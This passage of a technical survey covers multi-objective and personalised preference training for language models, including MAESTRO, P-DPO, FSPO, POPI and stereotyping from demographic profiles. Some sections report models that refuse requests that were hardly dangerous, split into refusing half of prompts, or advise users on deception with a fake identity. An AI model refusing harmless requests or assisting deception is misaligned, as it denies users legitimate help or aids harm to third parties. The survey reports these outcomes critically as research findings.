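The way preferences change the ranking of responses probably explains part of this. When two scores conflict strongly, a gain on one usually comes with a similar loss on the other, so the better response in a pair changes when the weights are nearly equal. Balanced draws then fall on both sides of that point. With weaker conflict, fewer pairs switch, and many of those that do switch only at lopsided weights. For example, if a pair's order changes when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.8, draws from (0.5, 0.5) pass that point 30% of the time, but draws from (5, 5) pass it only 2% of the time. With (5, 5), the model can therefore ignore the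 preference and still choose correctly 98% of the time.

Sampling too many extreme preferences causes a different problem. For a harmful request, refusing earns a high reward at one extreme, and answering fully earns a high reward at the other. A model that rarely trains on the preferences in between is rarely rewarded for a careful partial answer, so it is unlikely to learn to give one.

The KL penalty can make a collapse worse. Early in training, a model that ignores $w$ in effect trains on the average preference. With two objectives and symmetric sampling, each reward then has half the weight it would have for a specialist in that objective, while the penalty keeps its full weight. Lee and colleagues got better trade-offs when they divided the penalty's coefficient by the number of objectives. They also loosened the limit on total KL divergence in those runs, so the coefficient may not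 explain the whole gain.

### How MAESTRO chooses its preferences

The best distribution depends on the objectives and may change as the model improves. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, therefore adjusts the Dirichlet parameters during training. Its goal is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\alpha \in [0.001,\,100]^M} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

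where $M$ is the number of objectives and $J_w$ is the average weighted reward when the user states $w$. The policy tries to raise this value, while an "adversary" tries to lower it by moving the sampling towards the preferences with the lowest weighted reward. The adversary is not a second language model. It is only a rule for updating the $M$ Dirichlet parameters.

The minimum runs over Dirichlet distributions rather than single preference vectors. With single vectors, training would concentrate on the worst preference and jump whenever another became worse. A Dirichlet distribution spreads the draws over nearby preferences, and capping its parameters at 100 keeps it from shrinking to a point. Even when both parameters are 100, about 5% of draws have weights more than 0.07 away from 0.5.

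All the parameters start at 1. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own $w_j$ from the current Dirichlet distribution, and generate one response to each.
2. Score the responses and replace each objective's scores with the smoothed ranks described earlier, $\tilde r_j$. Compute $R_j = w_j \cdot \tilde r_j$ and the batch average $b$.
3. Estimate how the expected reward changes with each parameter:

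$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_j (R_j-b)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(\textstyle\sum_m \alpha_m)\big)$$

4. Update each parameter by multiplication, $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$, and clamp the result between 0.001 and 100. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
5. Draw 64 prompts, each with a new preference from the updated distribution, and train the policy on them with PPO.

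In step 3, $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. The last bracket measures how far the log of a weight is above its expected value. If high weights on helpfulness tend to come with low $R_j$, the gradient for helpfulness is negative and its parameter grows. Updating the parameters by multiplication keeps them positive, and the lower clamp stops the estimate's variance from growing without limit.

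For example, with a batch of four responses and both parameters set to 1, each bracket is $\log w_{j,i}+1$, because $\psi(2)-\psi(1)=1$. The average of $R_j$ is 0.5.

| $w$ (helpfulness, harmlessness) | $R_j$ | $R_j-b$ | Bracket, helpfulness | Bracket, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.89 | −1.30 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
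| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.30 | 0.89 |

Multiplying the last two columns by $R_j-b$ and averaging gives $\hat g = (-0.124,\, 0.127)$. The parameters become $e^{0.0124}=1.012$ and $e^{-0.0127}=0.987$, and the average weight on helpfulness rises from 0.500 to 0.506. One noisy batch therefore changes this weight little, but a hundred updates with the same gradients would raise it to about 0.92.

Lee and colleagues describe the adversary's update as a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the max-min goal, because each rank depends on the other responses in the batch.

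### Results and the test against fixed distributions

Lee and colleagues ran the main comparison five times on BeaverTails and TL;DR. The ranges below are one standard deviation, and the lowest weighted reward is each method's result on its worst of the eleven tested preferences.

| Objectives | Measure | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Rewarded Soups | Rewards-in-Context | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
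| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 7.72 ± 0.32 |
| | Lowest weighted reward | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Humour, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 4.46 ± 0.09 |
| | Lowest weighted reward | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Summary quality, faithfulness | Hypervolume | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.47 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
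| | Lowest weighted reward | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.62 |

MAESTRO clearly leads on both assistant tasks, but on summaries it does worse on its worst preference than three of the other methods do on theirs. For HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues plot the trade-offs but do not report hypervolumes. MAESTRO's trade-offs were among the best for both pairs of objectives, and matched or exceeded those of specialists.

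These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sampling, because the methods also differ in how they use the preference and how they train. Lee and colleagues tested sampling itself in the ablation mentioned earlier, where they fixed the Dirichlet parameters at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) or (5, 5) on HH-RLHF. Only (5, 5) matched MAESTRO's range on harmlessness and helpfulness, but it was the worst of the three on humour and helpfulness. None of the three did as well as MAESTRO on both pairs.

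The ablation supports adapting the distribution to the objectives, but is weaker evidence for adapting it continuously. It compares only three fixed settings, and one tuned to each task might come closer to the adaptive distribution's results. Lee and colleagues don't report how the parameters moved during training. A useful test would be to restart training with the parameters fixed at the adversary's final values. If the results were equally good, the adversary would mainly be a way to tune the distribution automatically.

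### Badly trained or just hard to satisfy

A low weighted reward can mean that the model has trained too little on a preference, or that the user wants conflicting things and no model could score highly. MAESTRO's adversary can't distinguish between these cases.

The earlier example with normally distributed scores shows how large the difference can be. The weighted reward of the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is $(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1 w_2)/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. At a correlation of −0.65, this is $1/\beta$ when all the weight is on one objective but only $0.175/\beta$ at equal weights, so balanced preferences seem poorly served even under the best possible policy.

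Using ranks doesn't remove this effect. Suppose a model follows preferences so well that each response's rank on an objective, from 0 to 1, equals the weight on that objective. Then $R = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at equal weights. The adversary would keep moving towards balanced preferences even though the model already followed every preference. Over the roughly 470 updates in one pass through BeaverTails, this alone could raise both parameters from 1 to about 3. Lee and colleagues did find much higher weighted rewards at the extremes than near the centre. They take this as a sign that the adversary focuses on preferences where the objectives really conflict. That is probably true, but more training may not help most on those preferences.

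The preference gap has the same limitation, because it measures how unequal the results are for different users, not how far each result is from what is possible. In the normal example, the ideal policy has a gap of $0.825/\beta$, and a model could have a smaller gap because it does worse at the extremes.

Measuring undertraining requires a comparison with a specialist at the same preference:

$$\text{shortfall}(w) = J_w(\text{specialist}) - J_w(\text{conditioned model})$$

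If the single model scores far below the specialist at $w$, sampling more preferences near $w$ during training may help. If the gap is close to zero, the preference is probably hard to satisfy. A single model is meant to avoid the need for a specialist for every preference, but training two or three for preferences with suspicious results is practical. Both models need the same rewards and KL penalty, and the specialist needs enough training for the comparison to be fair.

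Developers can also look for preferences that the model ignores. *ReSteer* (2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions. It estimates how much information the instruction gives about the robot's next action, and collects more training data in situations where it gives almost none. This raised the rate of successful steering to 80%, a modest gain over the 75% from random sampling. *ReSteer* also found that a robot can react strongly to an instruction and still do the wrong thing. For a language model, developers can find ignored preferences by running the earlier log-probability check on neighbouring preferences.

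### Fixed grids and widening schedules

In MOC, He and colleagues draw each training preference from eleven vectors, spaced 0.1 apart from (0, 1) to (1, 0), instead of sampling from a continuous distribution. If each vector is equally likely, 18% of the draws are exact extremes, which such a distribution almost never produces. Any preference not among the eleven lies between two of them, so the model only has to interpolate.

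He and colleagues tested the interpolation with four groups of random weights on two pairs of objectives. MOC ordered the settings correctly every time, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00, while Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.60 and 1.00. This was an easy test of unseen preferences, since no weight can be more than 0.05 from one in the grid. Grids also become impractical with more objectives, because the number of vectors grows as fast as the number of test settings discussed earlier.

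Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result that equally spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front. If ten of the eleven settings give nearly the same scores, adding settings where the scores change is more useful than more training on all eleven.

LambdaMix starts with balanced preferences and widens the range. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four target vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random vector. At update $s$ of 500, they raise each weight $a_m$ of the target to a power and rescale:

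$$w_m = \frac{(a_m+10^{-8})^{s/150}}{\sum_j (a_j+10^{-8})^{s/150}}$$

At $s=0$, the power is zero and every target becomes (0.5, 0.5). The target (1, 0) gives a first weight of 0.77 by update 10 and 0.99 by update 38, so the widening is nearly complete after 8% of training. From then on, about half of the updates use nearly extreme preferences and a quarter use equal weights. The weights from the random vector match the vector itself at update 150 and then become more extreme. For example, a target of (0.7, 0.3) would end near (0.94, 0.06).

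LambdaMix therefore trains on few intermediate preferences, yet its scores often change smoothly across the eleven test settings. Mixing the adapters probably makes this possible, because a 70/30 mix is well defined even if the model never trained on it. A prompted model has no built-in way to interpolate. Karouzos and Aletras don't say which preferences their prompting baseline trained on. If it used the same schedule, that could help explain its narrow range. They also didn't compare the schedule with ordinary random sampling, so there is no direct evidence that the gradual start helps.

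### Choosing a distribution and spotting collapse

The evidence covers only a few pairs of objectives, so short pilot runs are safer than a universal default. A reasonable procedure for two objectives is:

1. Run the earlier agreement check. If the objectives conflict strongly, start with Dirichlet parameters of 1. If they conflict weakly, start with 0.5 to 0.7.
2. Reserve 10–20% of the draws for exact extremes. This matters more with three or more objectives, where even sampling rarely comes close to them. For a prompted model, draw a new preference for each prompt.
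3. Run short pilots with parameters of 0.5, 1 and 5, keeping everything else the same.
4. At several checkpoints, test each pilot at (0, 1), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0) on the same few hundred prompts. Plot both average scores, and also the scores of individual answers.
5. Continue with the pilot whose range is growing without losing quality. A narrow range at the first checkpoint isn't yet a collapse, since MO-ODPO's range widened considerably after its first pass over the data.

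The plot of individual answers is needed to catch a two-mode collapse. If a model given equal weights refuses half of the prompts and answers the rest without caution, its average scores fall midway between the extremes and can look like a good balance, but its individual scores form two separate clusters.

| Pattern in the pilot | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of answers, with few in between | Too many extreme preferences | Raise the Dirichlet parameters |
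| Nearly the same scores at every setting, while specialists differ | Too many balanced preferences, a heavy KL penalty or too little training | Lower the parameters, then reduce the penalty or train longer |
| Nearly the same scores at every setting, for specialists too | Little room for a trade-off under these rewards and this penalty | Change the objectives or the penalty |
| One region far below a specialist trained there | Too few draws in that region | Add draws there |

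An adaptive method like MAESTRO is most useful when there are too many objectives to cover with pilot runs, or when the preferences the model handles poorly change during training. Developers using one should record its parameters at every update and draw a fixed share of preferences evenly from the whole range, so that training still covers that range if the adversary concentrates on a preference that no model could satisfy.

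## Training on written profiles and on users' past choices

Preference weights cover only the objectives that developers have listed and can score. Someone who wants a chatbot to listen like a friend can't ask for this by setting weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Other methods replace the weights with information about the person, which can be a written description, a few of the person's past choices between answers, or a learned list of numbers called an embedding.

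### How the training objective changes

Ordinary DPO pools everyone's comparisons. If 70% of people prefer the longer of two summaries, the loss is lowest when the model gives that summary a 70% chance of being preferred, so the model learns to favour length for everyone, including the other 30%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that fitting one reward to pooled comparisons amounts to majority voting.

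The personalised version is MO-ODPO's loss with some information $c_u$ about user $u$ in place of $w$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(c_u)\big)$$

As in MODPO, $\Delta$ measures how much more training has raised the probability of $y^+$ than that of $y^-$. Here the user's own choice determines which response is $y^+$, so training needs no list of objectives. In reinforcement learning, a personal reward $r(x,y,c_u)$ replaces the weighted reward $w \cdot r(x,y)$, and the KL penalty stays the same.

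| Form of $c_u$ | How the model receives it | What a new user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | As text before the prompt | A description |
| Past choices | As text, or through a network that turns them into a code | A few comparisons |
| Learned code | As vectors in place of words | Enough comparisons to train a code, or nothing if a default code will do |

As with MO-ODPO, a pair of answers teaches the model to use $c_u$ only if users disagree about which is better.

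### Training on varied system messages

A system message is text that sets a chatbot's general behaviour before the conversation starts. Open models in 2024 had been trained mostly with generic system messages such as "You are a helpful assistant". Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* that these models did not adapt well to a user's stated values.

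GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages for each of 66,000 instructions, describing users with different values, and an answer to suit each message. For a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python, one message described a learner with basic programming knowledge who likes to see several approaches. The matching answer was longer than the usual one-line function.

Their main model, Janus, is a 7-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned to imitate these answers. For a DPO version, they used an answer written for one system message as $y^+$ and an answer to the same instruction under a different system message as $y^-$. The rejected answer may be just as good in general, so the model has to use the profile to tell which answer is preferred.

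Human raters judged Janus at least as good as GPT-4 in 66.4% of comparisons on 921 new combinations of system message and instruction. They followed a scoring guide for each case, so they judged whether the answer matched the description rather than whether they liked it themselves.

Written profiles can describe qualities that nobody listed in advance. The Janus data contain about 6,000 kinds of value, far more than anyone could train reward models for. But users lose the exact control that numeric weights give them, such as raising a weight from 0.6 to 0.7, because phrases like "fairly concise" and "quite concise" have no agreed order. Developers also can't trace a Pareto front by stepping through profiles, because two profiles can differ in many ways at once. One compromise is to use numbers for the few objectives that need precise settings and text for everything else.

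### P-DPO: a learned code for each user

Many people can't describe their preferences fully. Personalised DPO (P-DPO), the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, uses people's past choices to learn the preferences they leave out. It gives each user a code $e_u$, a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the prompt as if they were words. Training adjusts the codes together with the model.

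New users have no code, so P-DPO also trains a generic one, $e_0$. If $\ell(e)$ is the personalised DPO loss with code $e$, the full loss for each comparison is

$$L = \lambda\, \ell(e_u) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(e_0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, every comparison trains the user's own code and the generic one equally. If the user has also written a description, the model receives it with either code.

There are two ways to build $e_u$. The individual version adds a personal offset to the generic code. The cluster version mixes $K$ shared codes using weights learned for each user. This resembles mixing adapters with $w$, except that training determines both the weights and what each weight represents. The cluster version also saves memory. If each code is ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, individual codes for 1,500 users take about 61 million numbers, while ten shared codes and the users' weights take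 about 0.4 million.

In a first test, Li, Zhou and colleagues relabelled the choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The model trained with P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The researchers call this ideal behaviour, since an empty answer is the shortest possible. The result shows that the codes work, but also that DPO can push a consistent preference far beyond anything the person chose.

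Their largest test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated the answers they received. But the main comparison covered only 76 samples from 20 of these people. GPT-4o played each user, using the user's description, feedback and other ratings. P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with an ordinary DPO model that also read the users' descriptions.

This is weak evidence that the codes capture personal taste. With 76 samples, the margin of error is about 11 points, and ties count as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 users were new to the model, so they had only the generic code. A version that used codes without descriptions won 51.3% on the same 20 users but 65.4% on a larger group of 70, which shows how much the results depend on the sample.

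### Computing a code from a few choices

P-DPO has to train a code for each user. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, instead train a network to compute one from any number of past choices, using an approach called neural processes:

$$z_u = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1(y_j^+, y_j^-)\right)$$

The network $h_1$ encodes each choice, and $h_2$ turns the average of these encodings into the user's code. In the DPO version, a similar network produces multipliers that rescale parts of the language model. Each training step splits one user's choices into two sets, computes the code from the first, and applies the DPO loss to the second.

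They tested it with simulated users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, using pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. Ordinary DPO could average no better than 50%. Given ten choices, the reward-model version nearly matched reward models trained for a single type.

The number of choices the model needs depends on which pairs the user has compared. If the two types disagree on a share $c$ of pairs and users never make mistakes, each choice reveals the user's type with probability $c$ and otherwise gives no information. After $n$ choices, the best possible guess is wrong with probability $(1-c)^n/2$. With normally distributed scores that have a correlation of 0.7, the types disagree on about 25% of pairs, so the guess is wrong 37% of the time after one choice and about 5% of the time after eight. A service that can ask a new user only a few questions should therefore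 use pairs that people disagree on. The model needs more choices from real users, because they differ in more than one way and choose less consistently.

### FSPO: conditioning on a few comparisons

Few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a user's past choices in the prompt. Each training step draws a user, places a few of that user's comparisons before a new question, and trains the model to favour the answer that the user preferred. The model needs no further training for new users.

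FSPO mainly uses a variant of DPO called IPO, whose loss is

$$L = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss stops widening the gap once it reaches $1/(2\beta)$. DPO has no such limit when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, which helps explain why P-DPO produced empty summaries. In FSPO's tests, however, the choice of loss barely mattered.

In an optional step called user description rationalization, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. Training rewards descriptions close to the true one, which is available because the training users are artificial.

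Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons with language models. For general questions, they started with 1,500 personas based on age, location and gender. They took three steps to make the data useful:

- They listed different viewpoints on each question and generated an answer from each, using several models. This lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.96 to 0.71.
- They added details to a persona whenever it did not settle which answer the person would prefer. A persona that doesn't mention diet, for example, might favour a vegan recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next.
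- They showed each pair to the labelling model in both orders and discarded it if the preferred answer changed.

Across three tasks, FSPO won an average of 87% of comparisons with the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, according to a language-model judge. These were the results on general questions:

| Method | Win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
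| IPO without any user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a generated description | 90.3% |
| True persona in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

Much of FSPO's gain is therefore not personal, since a model with no information about the user already won 72.4%.

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who first chose between pairs of answers and then compared FSPO's answers to new questions with those of other models. Participants preferred FSPO to the untrained model 68.2% of the time and to a model trained by imitation 72.3% of the time. This is better evidence than most personalisation studies offer, because people judged answers meant for them. But the study didn't compare FSPO with the IPO model without user information, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation. A direct test would compare the answer written for each participant with one that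 the same model wrote for another participant.

### POPI: training the summary

Eight of a user's past comparisons can add about 3,000 tokens to every prompt. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write a short summary $z$ of whatever is known about a user, and a second model to answer using only the summary and the prompt.

The summariser has no correct summaries to imitate. Instead, POPI judges a summary by how well it helps the second model, the generator, tell the user's preferred answer from the rejected one. Training has two stages:

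1. The summariser writes several summaries for a user. Each one's reward is minus the personalised DPO loss, with $z$ as the user information and the generator frozen. GRPO then makes the better summaries more likely, with a KL penalty to keep them readable.
2. The generator trains on the same loss, using the finished summaries. Developers can skip this stage.

Suppose a user prefers short answers. If the summary is "wants brief explanations", the expression inside the sigmoid might be 2, giving a reward of −0.13. If the summary is "interested in science", the expression might be 0, giving a reward of −0.69, so GRPO would favour the first summary.

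Chen and colleagues tested POPI on FSPO's three datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates over the untrained model.

| User information | Generator | Tokens (explanations) | Explanations | Reviews | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Trained | 3,175 | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Summary without training | Trained | 536 | 40.4% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Learned code (LoRe) | Trained | 1 | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
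| POPI summary | Frozen | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| POPI summary | Trained | 53 | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The first row is essentially FSPO, but its 38.7% on general questions is far below the 82.6% that Singh and colleagues reported with a base model of the same size. Chen and colleagues used DPO, 20,000 examples and a low learning rate, so their version of FSPO was probably weak. POPI clearly saves tokens, but its advantage in quality is less certain.

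The same model correctly predicted 65.3% of users' choices on general questions, even though its own answers usually lost. Testing how well a model ranks existing answers is therefore a poor substitute for testing the answers it writes.

Written summaries also work with other models, unlike a learned code, which works only with the model it was trained with. When eight other models generated answers using POPI's summaries, those answers had an average win rate of 70.8% on explanations and 79.9% on reviews against the same models' answers without user information. On general questions the average was only 52.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the summaries than without them (37.6%). Users can also read a written summary and correct its mistakes.

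### Larger populations

In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) created AlignX, a dataset of over 1.3 million personalised preference examples. It describes users by their demographics, their own posts or their past choices, and places them in a space of psychological and behavioural dimensions. The 1.3 million are examples, not people whose preferences anyone has tested.

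When Chen and colleagues trained on 7% of AlignX, the kind of user information mattered much more than the method. A model that read the original information predicted 92.5% of choices from demographics, but only 56.0% from past choices and 57.4% from users' posts. A score of 50% means no better than the untrained model. Real people's tastes are unlikely to follow so closely from their demographics. The dataset's labels probably depend on the demographic descriptions, in which case the high score mostly measures how well the model recovers the labelling rule.

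### When user codes collapse

A learned code can carry no information at all. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this problem in variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method for training personalised reward models. VPL's encoder reads a user's choices and produces a normal distribution over codes $z$, with mean $\mu$. The reward model then scores answers using $z$. The loss is

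$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big) + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The KL term here keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution and does not involve the reference model. It is zero when every user gets that distribution. If the reward model can predict most choices from the answers alone, it can ignore $z$, and the encoder then lowers the loss by giving every user the same distribution. A policy trained on this reward would give every user the same kind of answer, however well it followed the reward.

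Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent an opposite user for each real one by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every comparison. If the code contains the user's preferences, its mean should change sign. They add a penalty whose main part is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

This value is 1 when the two means are the same, as in a collapse, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A second part keeps the variances similar, because a user's opposite should be equally easy to identify. The method also lets codes follow distributions more complex than the normal distribution, and strengthens a code's effect on the reward when the code carries a clear signal.

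They tested it on simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as honesty, as scored by GPT-4. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy, two types of user | Codes in use | Accuracy, four types | Codes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

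"Codes in use" is the share of the code's dimensions that vary between users. With four types, VPL collapsed at every KL setting tested, and the swap method prevented this. With two types, VPL's codes varied a lot but improved accuracy by only 0.1 points over a single reward, so variation alone doesn't show that a code is useful. A stronger check is to give the model another user's code and see whether its predictions get worse.

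Kim and Kim tested only reward models, so the benefit to a language model's answers is still unknown. *P-GenRM*, another personalised reward model, groups people into prototypes to make up for the shortage of data on new users.

### Agents that plan for a particular user

Personal preferences also affect what an agent should do. One user might want a day in Tokyo planned around museums, and another around anime. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent with a written user profile and two rewards, one for doing the task well and one for suiting the user.

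Their method, PARPO, standardises the quality reward within each group of attempts, as GRPO does. For the personal reward, it also keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ for each user:

$$A^{\text{pers}} = \frac{R^{\text{pers}} - \max\big(\bar R^{\text{pers}},\; m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)}{\sqrt{v_u}}$$

Here $\bar R^{\text{pers}}$ is the group's average. The final advantage is a fixed weighted sum of the two parts. Suppose a user's rewards usually average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\gamma = 1$. If two new plans score 0.3 and 0.5, PARPO compares both with 0.6 and discourages them. GRPO would encourage the second only because it scored higher than the first.

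In the formula, the running mean sets a minimum for the baseline, which can still rise with the group's average. Zhang, Li and colleagues say the opposite, that the running mean stops the baseline from drifting too far above a user's usual reward.

On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, the full system scored 0.771 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723, and removing the agent's memory of useful skills lowered it to 0.701. Removing the learned preference model lowered it only to 0.760. Removing just one of that model's two halves lowered it to about 0.72, so a partial preference model seems to be worse than none.

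### Synthetic users and real users

Most of these methods learn from invented users, and almost none let people judge answers written for them.

| Method | Source of the preferences | Who judged | Did people judge answers meant for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | Profiles and answers by GPT-4 Turbo | Human raters, GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| P-DPO (main test) | Ratings by PRISM participants | GPT-4o playing the user | No |
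| Neural processes | Simulated types | The types' own labels | No |
| FSPO | Language models labelling for personas | A language model, 50 people | Yes, the 50 people |
| POPI | FSPO's personas, AlignX | GPT-4o, dataset labels | No |
| Swap-guided | Simulated types | The types' own labels | No |
| PARPO | Benchmark profiles, data on online merchants | Language models, 15 experts | No |

FSPO gives the only direct measure of the gap between personas and real people. Its win rate over the untrained model fell from 82.6% with personas to 68.2% with people. Some drop is expected, because personas are designed to have consistent tastes and the labelling and judging models resemble each other. GPT-4o is a weak substitute for the user it plays, because language-model judges predicted users' own reactions poorly in the earlier tests.

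More realistic profiles may narrow the gap. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* compares invented profiles with ones summarised from real posts on the social network Bluesky. All five base models gave better answers to open questions when trained with the real profiles. With Gemma 3 4B, invented profiles lowered the average score from 6.64 to 6.22 out of 10, while real ones raised it to 7.46. But a language model still guessed what each person would want, and it also judged the answers. The real profiles did not improve predictions of PRISM participants' choices.

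*PersonalLLM*, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues, simulates users with varied preferences among many good answers instead of using personas based on broad traits. This should reduce stereotypes in the training data, but the users are still simulated.

### Stereotyping from demographic profiles

Age, gender and nationality are easy to put in a profile, but they give little information about an individual. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic details of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 questions.

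The profiles made predictions more accurate for five of the seven models, but often only slightly. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. The models also placed people too close to their group's typical answers. In 83.2% of cases, Qwen2.5 72B's predicted answers were closer to the group's median than the person's own answers were. The answers of another randomly chosen group member would be closer about 50% of the time.

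An ideal predictor could score well above 50% on this measure without any prejudice. If it knows only someone's demographics, it should guess near the middle of their group, because that keeps its average error low. The harm comes from treating the guess as knowledge of the person. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are clearer evidence of a fault, because profiles made its predictions less accurate and still moved them towards the group for 69.4% of people.

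Replacing the profile with a conversation that indirectly revealed the same details lowered GPT-5.1's stereotyping figure from 80.8% to 32.4%. But its predictions about the individual became less accurate than with no information at all.

Models also add traits that nobody stated. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on invented people and found that the rate of unsupported inferences was 44.8% for people who fit common stereotypes and 37.0% for those who defied them. The gap appeared in every model. Stereotypes made up less than half of the unsupported inferences, so a written summary such as POPI's needs to be checked for invented traits of every kind.

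Speech models can pick up demographic cues from the voice alone. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when gender was irrelevant. Stating the speaker's gender increased both adaptation and stereotyping.

Developers can reduce the risk by building profiles from stated preferences and past choices, and by including demographics only when the task needs them. They can test the model by changing a demographic detail that is irrelevant to the question and checking whether the answer changes. This test needs more than one wording, because *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that different cues for the same group led to inconsistent conclusions about bias.

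## What the model does when preferences conflict

An accurate profile doesn't always settle what the answer should be. Its objectives may conflict, or the developer's rules may forbid following a preference in it. The user may want something today that differs from their profile, or several people with different profiles may have to share one answer. These conflicts are about what a good answer is, so they remain even if training resolves every conflict between gradients.

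### Blending, switching and answers good on both counts

Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and full compliance scores the reverse. If the two scores have equal weight, a model can refuse half of the requests and comply fully with the rest, or it can give every request a partial answer that scores 5 on both. Both strategies earn an average weighted reward of 5, so the reward doesn't favor either. The model would earn 8 if it found an answer that scored 8 on both.

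With equal weights, MAESTRO's answer about hunting for fun comes close to satisfying both preferences, since the added advice about laws and licences makes it only slightly less useful. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refused, although the equal-weights answer was hardly dangerous. Lee and colleagues print answers for only three settings, so the example doesn't show whether the model becomes gradually more cautious as the weight on harmlessness rises from 50% to 100% or switches abruptly to refusing.

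In the example from Gupta and colleagues, a user wants to get a job with a fake identity. Three models answered at two settings:

| Model | 80% helpfulness | 80% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model trained with reinforcement learning | Advises on the deception | Refuses |
| Rewards-in-Context | Advises on the deception and warns of trouble if caught | Refuses |
| MO-ODPO | Advises against it and lists the risks | Refuses and mentions the penalties |

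The model trained with reinforcement learning switches between the preferences, while Rewards-in-Context blends them at the helpful setting. Gupta and colleagues describe the helpful-setting answers from both Rewards-in-Context and MO-ODPO as helpful and harmless. This is too generous to Rewards-in-Context, because a warning about getting caught does nothing for the employer. A helpful and harmless answer might explain how someone with a problem in their past can apply honestly, but none of the published excerpts does this.

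LambdaMix's answers about manipulation in marketing show how bad a compromise can be. The last column is the weighted reward for a user with equal weights.

| Weight on harmlessness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines and offers ethical strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity tactics and warns against faking them | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
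| 0 | Explains price anchoring, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

Of the three answers, the one generated for the user with equal weights scored worst under those weights. The answer generated with no weight on harmlessness scored higher on both objectives. This is a single prompt scored by learned reward models, but a model that behaves well on average can still give a user a poor answer.

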